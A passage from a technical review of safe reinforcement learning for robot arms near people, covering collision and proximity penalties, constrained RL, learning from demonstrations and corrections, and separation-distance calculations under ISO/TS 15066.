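Early in training, collisions are too common because the policy still moves partly at random, and it has hardly ever completed the task. Each collision subtracts 1,300 from the score and each success adds 1, so the easiest way for the policy to improve its score is to stay away from everything.

Braun and colleagues produced this failure in simulation. Their arm had to press a button set in a box, and was penalized for touching any other part of the box. The baseline method, which trains several different policies for the same task, learned to press the button under the normal penalty. When they greatly increased the penalty, its policies avoided the box entirely, and returns ended near zero. A variant that explored by adding noise to the network's parameters hit the box so often during training, even under the normal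 penalty, that its final policies tended to avoid the box.

A robot that never approaches the pile is safe but useless, so an engineer would probably lower the penalty until the robot worked again. The final penalty would then reflect how high it could be set before learning failed, rather than how bad an injury is.

Good examples can help a robot learn its task despite a heavy penalty. Braun and colleagues first searched for whole trajectories that pressed the button, then drew half of every training batch from the best of them. All the resulting policies pressed the button under the same heavy penalty, although with lower returns than before. Human demonstrations might also help the sorting arm learn its task.

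Massiani and colleagues also warn that very large penalties can impair exploration and cause numerical problems, and expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. They add that engineers often cannot compute that penalty.

### Penalizing proximity as well as contact

A contact penalty is zero whether the arm passes a person at one millimeter or at half a meter. If the objective also penalizes time, the best route is the shortest one that avoids contact, and that route may pass very close to the person. Increasing the contact penalty does not change this as long as the robot can judge the distance perfectly.

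Hao tested whether a larger penalty nevertheless produces a wider margin. The simulated arm could not observe the pillars, whose positions varied by up to 15 millimeters around fixed points, so it had to learn from the reward where they usually stood. The standard penalty was 0.2 for each step inside a pillar, and Hao raised it to 5 and then to 10. Another version kept the standard penalty and added a cost for coming within 80 millimeters of a pillar. At a distance $d$ from the surface, this cost was proportional to

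$$\Phi(d) = \left(\frac{80 - d}{80}\right)^2$$

The table shows the arm's smallest distance from the pillars in training conditions, and the share of attempts that reached the goal without a collision as pillar size increased.

| Reward | Clearance | 30 mm radius (as in training) | 40 mm | 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact penalty 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Contact penalty 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
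| Contact penalty 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Contact penalty 0.2 plus proximity cost | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

The largest penalty reduced collisions with pillars of the familiar size from 6.5% of attempts to 1.0%. But it produced a robust margin in only 2 of 10 training runs, while the proximity cost produced one in all 30. Hao did not test penalties above 10, so a larger one might have worked.

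Giving the arm the pillars' positions and thickness made no clear difference without the proximity penalty. It still collided in 13.5% of attempts at the training radius and 83.1% at the largest radius. For the sorting arm, this suggests that adding a camera view of the person's hands will not make the arm keep its distance unless the learning objective also rewards it for doing so.

The margin lengthened the arm's path by about 19%, and doubling the weight of the proximity penalty prevented the arm from learning to reach the goal in 3 of 10 training runs. The arm had also learned a fixed margin that would not have helped if the pillars had moved to new places, and people move much more than 15 millimeters.

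When a collision ended the attempt, arms without the proximity cost ended up colliding in every attempt, so Hao let the arm pass through the pillars instead. Hao does not explain the collisions, but the loophole that Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe is a plausible reason. Almost every step before success had a negative reward, and a collision would have stopped those negative rewards with a single penalty of 0.2 points.

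### ContactRL: a reward for gentle contact

The arm in *ContactRL* cannot simply keep its distance, because it has to take a screw or another small object from a person's palm. Mulkana and colleagues therefore made the reward depend on contact force. Reaching the object earns 500 points. Their force term has separate formulas for contact below and above the 50-newton threshold, but both simplify to

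$$r_{\text{force}} = 50 - F$$

where $F$ is the force on the palm in newtons. The lightest touch earns almost 50 points and a contact of 100 newtons loses 50.

The penalty for hard contact is still small compared with the reward for arriving. Even with a weight of 2 on the force term, the arm would have to press with 300 newtons to cancel out the 500 points for arriving. The reward still encourages gentle contact because a gentle arrival earns the same 500 points and takes only slightly longer. With a discount factor of 0.99, arriving one step later loses about 5 points, and at a weight of 2, pressing with 2.5 newtons less force makes up for that.

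They compared five versions of the reward over 1,000 simulated attempts. Adding the force term with a weight of 1 cut the share of attempts with forces above 50 newtons from 52% to 13%, with no loss of speed. Doubling its weight made the arm too cautious. A term penalizing abrupt changes between steps evened out the speed, but the arm still approached the hand too fast. The full reward also encouraged large steps far from the hand and small ones close to it. It had the fastest safe completion time, a median peak force below 10 newtons and a violation rate of 0.2%, and it succeeded in about 87% of attempts.

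Mulkana and colleagues did not rely on the trained policy alone when they moved to a real arm. In simulation, random variation in its actions still caused occasional late surges in speed. They added a shield, a form of safety filter that caps the gripper's kinetic energy at 0.30 joules. For the mass they assume, 0.93 kilograms, this is a speed limit of

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.30}{0.93}} \approx 0.80 \text{ m/s}$$

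If the policy commands a speed above the cap, the shield slows the motion without changing its direction. The cap limits force only indirectly, because the peak force also depends on how stiff the hand and gripper are.

Twelve people then held out five kinds of object in two hand positions, three times each, for a total of 360 handovers. The force on the palm stayed below 10 newtons in every trial and below 7 in 95% of them. This is encouraging for the policy and shield together, but their contributions can't be separated because the shield was always on. Even at the simulated violation rate of 0.2%, 360 trials would contain fewer than one violation on average. Participants were also told to act cautiously, and some moved their hands slightly to help the gripper. In a separate test, only half of 30 reaching movements ended within a centimeter of the target, partly because the shield suppressed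 small corrections at the end.

### Limits on expected cost

The calculation above started from a tolerable collision rate and worked back to a penalty. Constrained RL does this automatically. It uses a constrained Markov decision process, which extends the standard model of RL (states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards) with a separate cost for unwanted events and a budget for that cost. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_C(\pi)$ its expected total cost per attempt, and $d$ the budget, the problem is

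$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

For the sorting arm, each collision could count as 1 and the limit could be 0.0001. The engineer then chooses an acceptable collision rate instead of guessing how heavily to penalize collisions.

The usual way to solve the problem is to turn the constraint back into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier:

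$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda \left( J_C(\pi) - d \right)$$

Training alternates between improving the policy at the current $\lambda$ and adjusting $\lambda$, which rises when recent attempts exceed the budget and falls when they stay under it.

This method is not always better than a well-designed reward. Mulkana and colleagues compared their reward with two constrained methods. One, which used a Lagrange multiplier, matched their reward's violation rate of 0.2% but succeeded in only 55.6% of attempts. The other, constrained policy optimization, succeeded in 33.3% of attempts and exceeded the force limit in 2.41%. They picked their reward from five variants, which may explain part of the gap.

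A budget for average cost has a more basic problem, as the two-speed example shows. Suppose the slow motion never causes a collision, the fast one causes a collision in 1% of attempts, and the budget is one collision per 10,000 attempts. The best policy under this constraint is to use the fast motion in 1% of attempts and the slow one in the rest. This meets the budget exactly, but anyone at the table during a fast attempt faces a risk 100 times the limit.

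Adjusting the multiplier may not produce even this policy. At $\lambda = 12.9$, the fast and slow motions score the same, so a policy that always hurries scores the same as one that hurries 1% of the time. Massiani and colleagues construct a similar example and conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks that permit some risk.

Average costs also hide how severe individual failures are. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy that has zero cost in 90 of 100 attempts and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one attempt in ten has a cost four times the budget. *SteinGate* (2026) likewise notes that a policy can offset rare catastrophic failures with many safe runs. If costs are discounted, as in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*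 (2026), an injury late in an attempt also counts for less than one at the start.

One remedy is to limit the average cost of the worst attempts, known as conditional value at risk. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) does this for a mobile robot, and adds cost once the robot is within a danger distance, before a collision occurs. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on simulated tasks in which a robot drives around hazards. In the worst 10% of attempts, the average cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Several methods also exceeded the budget for average cost across all attempts, because the multiplier does not guarantee that a neural network policy will stay within it.

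They then tried four families of stricter constraints, including some aimed directly at the worst attempts. On the navigation task where they compared these constraints most fully, returns fell towards zero while the cost of the worst attempts stayed above five times the budget. Results were much better for simulated walking and running robots with a speed limit. One method kept the worst 10% of attempts within the budget in every training run on three of four such tasks.

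A robot can always obey a limit on its own speed by slowing down. In the navigation tasks, the hazards may have been in places where the robot had to go, just as the person's hands are at the sorting table. Tetteh and Fleming offer this as one possible explanation, but they did not isolate the cause.

Averaging over the worst 10% of attempts is also too coarse for very rare injuries. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 injures someone, and an injury counts as 1 and a harmless run as 0. The worst 1,000 of 10,000 attempts then contain one injury and 999 harmless runs, so their average is 0.001, just ten times the overall average. A limit on the average over a much smaller fraction would be more sensitive, but that average would take many more attempts to estimate. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes the general point that such methods depend on credible probability estimates.

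### The case for training safety into the policy anyway

Although none of these methods bounds what the robot will do, there are good reasons to train the policy to avoid unsafe actions rather than rely on a safety filter alone.

The most practical reason to train a careful policy is that it triggers fewer emergency stops. Suppose the arm that takes 7 seconds per part makes the filter stop it in one attempt out of five, and each stop adds 15 seconds. Its average time rises to 10 seconds, which cancels the gain from moving faster. Mulkana and colleagues also note that replacing a policy's actions can make a robot's movements jerky, which is particularly unwelcome during contact. If the filter is active during training, each stop delays success, so discounting alone favors policies that stay out of the person's way.

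Training can also make a policy more likely to choose some permissible motions than others. A filter with a limit of 50 newtons allows contacts of both 5 and 45 newtons, whereas the force term in *ContactRL* rewards the lighter one. Learned avoidance can also help when a sensor misses an obstacle. Hao points out that filters need information about an obstacle at run time, while the arm trained with the proximity cost kept clear of pillars it could not observe, as long as they stood roughly where they had been during training.

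The most ambitious hope is that policies will learn to anticipate people. A critic trained with a collision penalty assigns lower value to situations that tend to lead to collisions, so the policy can change course well before it has to brake. For example, the sorting arm could learn to take parts from the far side of the pile while the person is leaning in.

Cao and colleagues' robot offers some evidence for this, although its reward penalized collisions only lightly. Its network used a map of where nearby pedestrians were, and where they would be if they kept walking at the same speed, to shift the planner's priorities between speed and distance from people. In simulated tests, the robot had few collisions and reached its goal more reliably than the best planner with fixed priorities. Cao and colleagues also had a real delivery robot drive 300 meters along a crowded corridor, but they trained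 it only with simulated pedestrians, who walked back and forth according to a standard model of crowd movement.

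## What demonstrations and human corrections teach about nearby people

Designing a reward requires putting a number on what makes a motion unacceptable near a person. Demonstrations may avoid this difficulty, because the people who record them already know not to hit anybody, and a robot could learn to be careful by copying them. This works only if the demonstrators encountered people in the workspace and their restraint shows in the recorded data. The policy must also learn the reason for that restraint, and later training on a reward must preserve it.

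### Demonstrations without people

Most demonstrations fail the first condition. Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *HABIT* that researchers usually collect robot data with nobody else in the scene. A robot cannot learn from such data to pause for another person's reaching hand, however considerate the operator is.

The researchers recorded 10,563 episodes, or 164 hours, of an operator steering two robot arms at a table that a second person is also using. In a third of the 60 tasks, the person and the robot work in parallel without touching, much as at the sorting table. For four test tasks, the same operator also recorded demonstrations with the second person absent. The researchers fine-tuned two vision-language-action models on each kind of data. They counted a trial as successful only if the robot did its work in the right order without touching the person or anything the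 person was holding.

Both models did better after training with a person present. The gains were largest in the two parallel tasks, waste sorting and box packing, where the robot had to yield two or three times per trial. This is good evidence that a robot can learn to yield by imitation when the recordings include yielding, but much weaker evidence of how reliably it does so. Each policy had only 20 trials per task, all with the same person, and a robot that collides in one trial out of ten would complete 20 trials without a collision about 12% of the time. Training with people present reduced collisions, but they were still the main failure in the parallel tasks.

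### Caution that never reaches the data

Demonstrations recorded near a person can teach a robot to respond to that person only if the recording captures what the operator reacted to. The operators in *HABIT* knew the order of the steps, so they could start the next one from memory before the other person had given the cue. A policy cannot learn to wait for a cue that comes after the movement. Song and colleagues therefore told each participant to act only on what they had just seen the other do, and banned any signal that the recordings would not capture. Operators also had to pull the arms back decisively whenever a collision was imminent, which made yielding a visible movement.

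An ordinary, careful demonstrator at a sorting table might wait for a co-worker to lean back before pressing "record", or agree with them out loud who goes first, so the robot arm never needs to yield in the resulting data.

Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. They found that demonstrations recorded in one batch before learning begins tend to be redundant, overly safe or suboptimal, and to cover few situations. Overly safe demonstrations contain few near misses, so a robot that drifts too close to someone has few examples of how to move away.

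### The reason behind a pause

A recorded demonstration shows that the arm paused, but not why. The policy might learn to pause for hands, or for an arrangement of parts that happened to be present when hands were. If people were visible but the operator never had to react to them, the policy might learn to ignore them.

*HABIT* varies the person's clothing, build and speed of movement, which rules out some of the false cues. In *Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (2025), a vision-language-action model controlled a conventional arm and a soft arm while people moved freely around them. The people had "zero influence" as long as they did not cover or interrupt the workspace, even when people had appeared in the training data. The paper treats this as robustness, and it is for finishing the task, but a co-worker has reason to worry about a robot that works as if they were not there.

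*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) states that imitation learning reproduces the behavior in its training data and does not explicitly enforce safety at run time. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues write in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) that diffusion policies, which generate motions by refining random noise, cannot guarantee safe behavior and need an external safety mechanism.

### What reward training does to caution

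Suppose the sorting arm has learned to pause for two seconds when a hand enters the pile. At ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.97, the pause reduces the discounted value of the success that follows by 46%. If people reach in during practice and the reward does not account for them, RL will tend to remove the pause. The reward does not directly affect the pause if nobody reaches in, but other changes to the network can still weaken it.

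Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *SHaRe-RL*, trained an arm to insert an industrial connector with a clearance of 0.2 to 0.4 millimeters. After three hours, the RL policy took 3.5 seconds and succeeded in all 20 test attempts. An expert steering the arm took 4.5 seconds, and an imitation policy took 7.4 seconds and succeeded 80% of the time. The researchers list pauses and "conservative behavior" among the flaws in human demonstrations that RL can overcome. They are right about a connector in an empty cell, but near other people a demonstrator may also pause because somebody's hand is in the way, and a completion reward does not distinguish that pause from one caused by awkward controls.

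In a similar example from *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, a policy learned to insert a plug from a 99-step demonstration and eventually needed only 54 steps. At the training discount factor of 0.97, the discounted reward for finishing in 54 steps is 3.9 times the reward for finishing in 99.

### How a correction enters training

An operator who watches the robot practice can restore some of the lost caution. When the policy proposes a motion $a_w$ and the operator overrides it with $a_p$, the robot carries out $a_p$. Luo and colleagues store only $a_p$, as another demonstration, so their data don't record that the operator rejected $a_w$. The alternative is to store both motions and treat the override as a preference for $a_p$ over $a_w$ in that situation.

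Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, turn the preference into an extra term in the policy's training loss:

$$L_{\text{pref}} = \beta(s)\left(\lVert a - a_p \rVert - \lVert a - a_w \rVert\right)$$

Here $a$ is the motion the current policy would choose in situation $s$. Minimizing the term moves $a$ towards the operator's motion and away from the rejected one. The weight $\beta(s)$ comes from a small network that learns to output values near zero where nobody intervened. Where somebody did, its target is

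$$\beta_{\text{target}}(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(Q(s,a_p) - Q(s,a)\right)}}$$

where $Q$ is the critic's estimate of the return. A correction therefore counts for more when the critic values the operator's motion above the policy's own.

This weighting works in the wrong direction for corrections that protect people. An operator who holds the arm back to avoid injuring someone's hand delays completion of the task, so a critic trained on the task reward will tend to value the correction less, which lowers its weight. The effect is limited because the target stays between 0.27 and 0.73 when estimated returns are between 0 and 1.

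Liu and colleagues use the same disagreement in the opposite way. If the critic values the rejected motion above the operator's, they subtract the difference from the estimated value of the steps before the takeover, with the largest reductions near the end of the faulty stretch. A critic that doesn't account for hands would therefore get a larger correction. But a separate model first has to find the faulty stretch by looking for a drop in estimated task progress. An arm that swings efficiently past someone's face is making good progress, so the model probably wouldn't detect a fault. A second term, similar to that of Mo and colleagues, would still pull the policy towards the operator's motion at the moment of takeover.

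*ReF-HIL* tries most directly to keep human behavior intact during reward training. A network learns from demonstrations and corrections to score motions by how close they are to what people did in similar situations. The method then defines a region, called the Human Action Fence, of motions that score at least 90% as high as a reference motion learned from successful human experience. Inside the region, RL can choose the motion with the highest value, with no penalty for departing from the human example. Outside it, the method sets a motion's value below that of the reference motion and lowers it further with distance, which steers the policy back toward the region.

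If the score followed a single bell curve around the reference motion, the region would extend only 0.46 standard deviations from it. This tight limit shapes training but does not block motions at run time. It also preserves only what people did, so if they worked in an empty cell, the region contains no examples of yielding to someone nearby.

### What the correction studies measured

All three methods outperformed that of Luo and colleagues on real robot arms:

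| Source | What a takeover changes | Tasks | Success rate | Luo and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues | Policy, through a weighted preference | Press a bell, push a ball, move a sandbag | 100%, 70%, 68% | 98%, 36%, 16% |
| *ReF-HIL* | Value estimates and the region of human-like motions | Push a block, unscrew a cap, assemble a gear, insert a plug, route cables | 92% to 100% | 0% to 17% |
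| Liu and colleagues | Value estimates and policy, through a preference | Press a toaster handle, insert a block, pick up an object, place an object, move a part between pegs | 63% to 95% | 10% to 85% |

The gaps partly reflect the tasks and training times each team chose, since the older method succeeded in every trial when Luo and colleagues tested it themselves. The region of human-like motions did not help on every task. Removing it for gear assembly raised *ReF-HIL*'s success rate from 95% to 100% and made attempts about half as long.

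The three studies measured success, how much the operator intervened, and how long attempts or training took, but not safety near people. The danger in the bell task is that the gripper tips the bell over by coming in from the side. A falling intervention rate does not show that the robot is becoming safer around people, because an operator watching the task may see no reason to step in when the arm passes close to somebody but still completes it.

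In Mo and colleagues' sandbag task, purely protective corrections taught the robot less well. When operators steered the arm away from unsafe regions instead of back towards the desired path, the success rate fell from 68% to 52%, and from 66% to 30% for a rival method that leans more on imitation. A team that judges its operators by how fast the robot learns would therefore have a reason to discourage such corrections.

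### The teacher within reach

In *A human-centered safe robot reinforcement learning framework with interactive behaviors*, Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) note that an RL method without a model of its surroundings cannot avoid a destructive action until it has tried that action or a similar one. A robot tries most of its new actions early in training, when the teacher has to intervene most often. In Mo and colleagues' system, the robot's first attempts are almost random.

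In every episode recorded for *HABIT*, a person worked within reach of the robot's arms and depended on the operator to pull the arms back in time. Testing the policies trained without people also put someone at risk of being hit, in tasks where collisions were the main failure. The score recorded whether the robot hit the person, but not how hard.

Some lessons are difficult to teach safely. Stranghöner and colleagues suggest that operators deliberately cause rare failures so that the policy learns to recover from them. This is sensible for a jammed connector, but teaching recovery from a near miss with a hand requires placing a real hand, or at least a realistic dummy, close to the robot.

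Teachers can also misjudge what the robot has learned. In some of the studies that Dallas and colleagues reviewed, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and responsiveness led people to adapt their teaching as if it were learning. A teacher who has seen a robot arm stop for their hand a few times might conclude that it always will, and start reaching in sooner.

Taking over is also a slow way to protect people. *ReF-HIL* lowers the estimated value of up to ten steps before each intervention, and ten steps last one second at its control rate. If a mistake begins one second before the operator reacts, an arm moving at half a meter per second has already traveled half a meter.

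### The case against constant supervision

*One Demonstration Is Enough* argues that robot training should not depend on constant human supervision. Operators are expensive, they get tired and their response times vary, and these problems get worse as training runs get longer. Its system, AutoSERL, replaces the operator's interventions with rules based on a single demonstration.

If the gripper strays more than 2 centimeters from the relevant stretch of the demonstrated path, the system guides it to a point further along. If the gripper gets stuck near the object for 20 steps, the system moves it back to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. Once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the system turns these rules off, because continued guidance eventually made the policy worse in a drawer-opening test.

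The trained policies succeeded in 50 out of 50 trials on each of six tasks, which included inserting plugs and hanging objects on hooks. Training took 8 to 45 minutes, no longer than with a human operator on five of the six tasks. For learning the task, the automatic rules are therefore a good substitute for a human operator. The paper did not measure fatigue or reaction times, but its criticism of human supervisors is plausible.

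The rules are a poor substitute for a human supervisor in protecting people. AutoSERL avoids obstacles only because the demonstrator's path avoided them. It cannot detect a co-worker who leans across that path, whereas even a tired supervisor would sometimes notice. If the arm had moved away from the co-worker, the rules could steer it back. The system does have one safety advantage that the paper does not stress, which is that the teacher no longer needs to be near the robot. Somebody still has to mark each attempt as a success or failure, but they can do that from behind a fence.

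### A force limit during training

Stranghöner and colleagues limit how hard the arm can push while it is still learning. Along each axis, a compliance layer caps the force that the policy can command at

$$F_{\text{lim}} = F_{\text{max}}\left[\alpha_{\text{min}} + (1 - \alpha_{\text{min}})\,e^{-F/\theta}\right]$$

where $F$ is the measured contact force, $F_{\text{max}}$ is 30 newtons, and $\theta$ sets how quickly the cap shrinks. In free space $F$ is zero and the full 30 newtons are available, so the arm moves normally. On contact, the measured force lowers the cap, which in turn lowers the force, until both settle at 5 newtons.

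The constants determine whether the swings die out. With $\alpha_{\text{min}} = 0$, an extra newton of measured force near the 5-newton target would lower the next cap by 1.8 newtons, and the swings would grow. With $\alpha_{\text{min}} = 0.12$, the same extra newton would lower the cap by 0.8 newtons, and the swings would die out.

In 20 tests, the researchers commanded 20 newtons against a rigid stop, and the measured force settled to within 1 newton of that target after 0.3 seconds on average. Operators recording demonstrations took 4.5 seconds per attempt with the cap, compared with 5.2 seconds under the kind of limit that Luo and colleagues use.

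For a teacher whose finger is caught between the connector and its housing, a steady 5 newtons is much better than 30. But the force can be higher during the first 0.3 seconds, and the initial impact depends on the arm's mass and speed, which the layer by design does not change. The mathematical guarantee also assumes rigid contact, in which the measured force follows the command. The force sensor is in the wrist, so it would not detect the robot's elbow pressing against somebody's shoulder.

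As a further protection, the policy controls only three directions of movement, and only during the final insertion. Fixed routines handle the rest, so an assessor can still check most of the arm's path in the traditional way.

### Rehearsal in a simulated copy

Sun and colleagues avoid physical trial and error. Before each attempt, a virtual robot takes one to two seconds to rehearse the whole episode in a simulated copy of the workspace. If it reaches the goal without a collision, the system sends its joint commands to the real arm. If it fails, the system updates the copy from the cameras, an operator demonstrates the task in virtual reality, and training resumes in simulation. The real arm moves only after the retrained policy has passed a rehearsal.

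In the main experiment, the researchers replaced a small obstacle with a larger one, and the existing policy collided with it. They then retrained the policy for 150,000 steps, or about two hours. With human demonstrations that stopped 5 to 10 centimeters short of the goal, their method succeeded 83% to 100% of the time, compared with 0% to 17% for the two methods with an imitation term. These rates are averages over six training runs. The spread implies that each final policy either always succeeded or always failed, so 83% means that five of the six policies worked and 17% means that one did.

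That is still a clear difference, but RL without demonstrations produced six working policies out of six in the same scene. The method's benefit there was preventing poor demonstrations from harming learning. Demonstrations were more useful when the researchers added a pillar to the scene. With complete demonstrations, the method then averaged 83%, while RL alone never succeeded.

Training in simulation protects the teacher. With the incomplete demonstrations, even the better method touched the wall or the obstacle in roughly 250 to 320 of 3,000 training episodes. With a real arm, some of those contacts could have hurt someone.

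The protection for a co-worker during normal operation is much weaker, because the obstacles were boxes and a pillar that stood still, while a person's hand changes the layout constantly. In three further scenes, a single layout change reduced the existing policies to 0 successes out of 100, and each change required another round of retraining.

A successful rehearsal shows that the planned motion is free of collisions in the scene the cameras last recorded. It can reveal a faulty policy or a crate that someone has left on the table. But a hand moving at one meter per second travels one to two meters during the rehearsal alone, and the motion can take another five seconds. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their system assumes an almost static scene, and that a motion judged safe in simulation may be unsafe by the time the arm carries it out.

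To account for a person who moves, the rehearsal would have to check the arm against every position the person could reach in the meantime. At one meter per second, a person could reach anywhere within six meters in six seconds, so the arm could never start. In three tenths of a second, the person could move only 30 centimeters, which leaves the arm room to work as long as it can stop in that time.

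## Separation distance: stopping before a person can be reached

Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) lets the arm move at full speed while nobody is near, then slows it as a person approaches so that it stops before they can reach it. Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety*, an interview with the robotics company Veo, explains that this approach treats a moving robot as hazardous and a stationary one as safe. SSM suits learned policies because the required separation distance depends on the arm's speed and braking performance, so an assessor does not have to predict its route.

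### Calculating the distance

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for collaborative robots from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines the smallest permissible gap as the protective separation distance. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula as

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

- $S_h$ is how far the person travels before the robot has come to rest.
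- $S_r$ is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake.
- $S_s$ is the robot's braking distance.
- $C$ is the reach allowance, or intrusion distance, which is how far a hand can get past the edge of the monitored area before the sensor responds.
- $Z_d$ is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- $Z_r$ is the uncertainty in the robot's own position. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* treats it as negligible, because it is typically about 0.1 millimeters.

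The formula is now a binding part of the main standard for industrial robot applications, as Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*.

Suppose the person and the robot move straight towards each other at speeds $v_h$ and $v_r$. The robot reacts after a time $T$ and then brakes at a constant rate $a$, so braking takes $v_r/a$ seconds, and

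$$S_p = v_h\left(T + \frac{v_r}{a}\right) + v_r T + \frac{v_r^2}{2a} + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The table applies this to a person walking at 1.6 meters per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, braking at 3.33 meters per second squared, and a total of 0.2 meters for the last three terms. The faster arm's speed is 43% higher, the same increase that cut the sorting time from 10 seconds to 7 in the earlier example.

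| | Arm at 1.0 m/s | Arm at 1.43 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 0.64 m | 0.85 m |
| Robot's travel before braking | 0.10 m | 0.14 m |
| Braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.31 m |
| Reach allowance and uncertainties | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Protective separation distance | 1.09 m | 1.50 m |

The person's travel makes up more than half of each total. The faster arm needs twice the braking distance. It also takes 0.13 seconds longer to stop, and the person walks another 0.21 meters in that time, which adds slightly more to the total than the longer braking distance does.

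A fixed separation distance can become too short if a robot gets faster with training. Suppose an assessor sets the distance at 1.09 meters for the arm's original, slower speed, and nobody changes it after the policy learns to move the arm at 1.43 meters per second. If someone walks straight at the arm, it will still be moving at 0.38 meters per second when they meet. If the person was 0.2 meters closer than the sensor indicated, it will be moving at 0.70 meters per second. Either a separate speed limit has to hold the arm to the speed the assessor assumed, or the system has to recalculate the distance as the arm's speed changes.

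### Delay and acceleration

Both the person and the robot keep moving during the reaction time, so an extra 0.1 seconds of camera delay adds $0.1 \times (1.6 + 1.0) = 0.26$ meters for the slower arm and 0.30 meters for the faster one. This raises the arms' separation distances to 1.35 and 1.80 meters. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses neural networks to locate people and lets the robot speed up when every part of their bodies is far enough away. The reaction time then has to include the longest time the network can take to process an image.

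The delay is much longer if the robot relies on its policy to detect the person. The vision-language-action model described earlier can execute 0.4 seconds of motion before it processes a new observation. That adds 1.04 meters to the slower arm's separation distance, for a total of 2.13 meters. A stop signal that bypasses the policy avoids this delay.

Published examples can make the distance look very short. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 meters for the UR10e, a common collaborative arm, before adding the reach allowance and the uncertainty in the person's position. The calculation assumes a top speed of 5 meters per second, a reaction time of 4 milliseconds, and a stop that takes 0.1 seconds and 50 millimeters. The speed is hard to reconcile with the stop, because an arm that brakes evenly from 5 meters per second in 0.1 seconds travels 250 millimeters.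 To stop within 50 millimeters in that time, it would have to start at only 1 meter per second. The reaction time is only two cycles of the robot's controller, which leaves no time for the sensor.

A learned policy may also make the arm speed up during the reaction time. An engineer who programs a fixed path knows where the arm accelerates, but a policy could command acceleration at any moment. If the slower arm accelerates at 2 meters per second squared for 0.1 seconds, it starts braking from 1.2 meters per second, and the separation distance grows from 1.09 to 1.26 meters. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* describes a formula for moving hazards that includes a term for such acceleration.

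### Fixed zones and measured distances

The simplest systems respond to where people are, not how fast they move. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes the usual arrangement of three areas. The robot runs at full speed while people are in the green area, slows down when someone enters the yellow area, and stops when someone enters the red one. Other installations surround the robot's whole workspace with a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the robot when a person breaks any of them.

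Fixed boundaries have to suit the worst case. With the numbers above, if the red area begins half a meter from the arm, the arm can't exceed 0.23 meters per second while a person is anywhere in the yellow area, because the person may be about to cross into the red one. If the person is at the outer edge of the yellow area, 1.5 meters from the arm, the arm could safely move at 1.43 meters per second.

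A system that measures positions continuously can run the arm at any speed between these. The next table lists the maximum permissible arm speed at each distance, calculated from the formula, with a faster hand or a slower camera for comparison.

| Distance to person | Person at 1.6 m/s | Hand at 2.0 m/s | Person at 1.6 m/s, 0.1 s extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.43 m/s | 1.24 m/s | 1.15 m/s |
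| 1.1 m | 1.01 m/s | 0.85 m/s | 0.73 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.65 m/s | 0.51 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.23 m/s | 0.14 m/s | 0 |

Much of the speed a policy gains through training is therefore useless near people. When the person is 1.2 meters away, any arm with these brakes has to stay below 1.12 meters per second, whatever speed its policy commands. When the person is closer than 0.36 meters, the arm can't move at all. At the sorting table, where the person's hands and the gripper reach into the same pile, SSM requires the person and the robot to take turns.

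Better sensing can shrink this distance. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that recompute everywhere the person and robot could be, and let the robot keep working with someone about 0.2 meters away. These systems need a continuous measurement of the person's pose, with known limits on its error and delay. The experiments used motion tracking, which is easier to set up in a laboratory than on a factory floor.

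Fixed zones are still simpler, because a light curtain does not have to recognize a person or estimate where a hand is. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* compares designs for a robot that fastens collars on an aircraft fuselage. One has a fence, another has sensors in fixed places, and the most flexible has a safety zone that moves with the robot. Some fasteners are harder to reach than others, so it helps to let people and robots work on the same fuselage. For a robot with its own bench, the extra sensing may not be worth adding.

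### How fast people approach

The assumed human speed affects the result more than any other number in the example, and it comes from a different standard. The current edition of ISO 13855, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), covers how far safeguards must be from a hazard. According to Pilz, a manufacturer of safety equipment, it sets 1.6 meters per second for walking and 2.0 for arms and hands. If the higher speed gives a distance above 0.5 meters, designers may recalculate with the lower one, but the new distance must be at least 0.5 meters. This is probably because a hand can move faster than the rest of the body only for about an arm's length.

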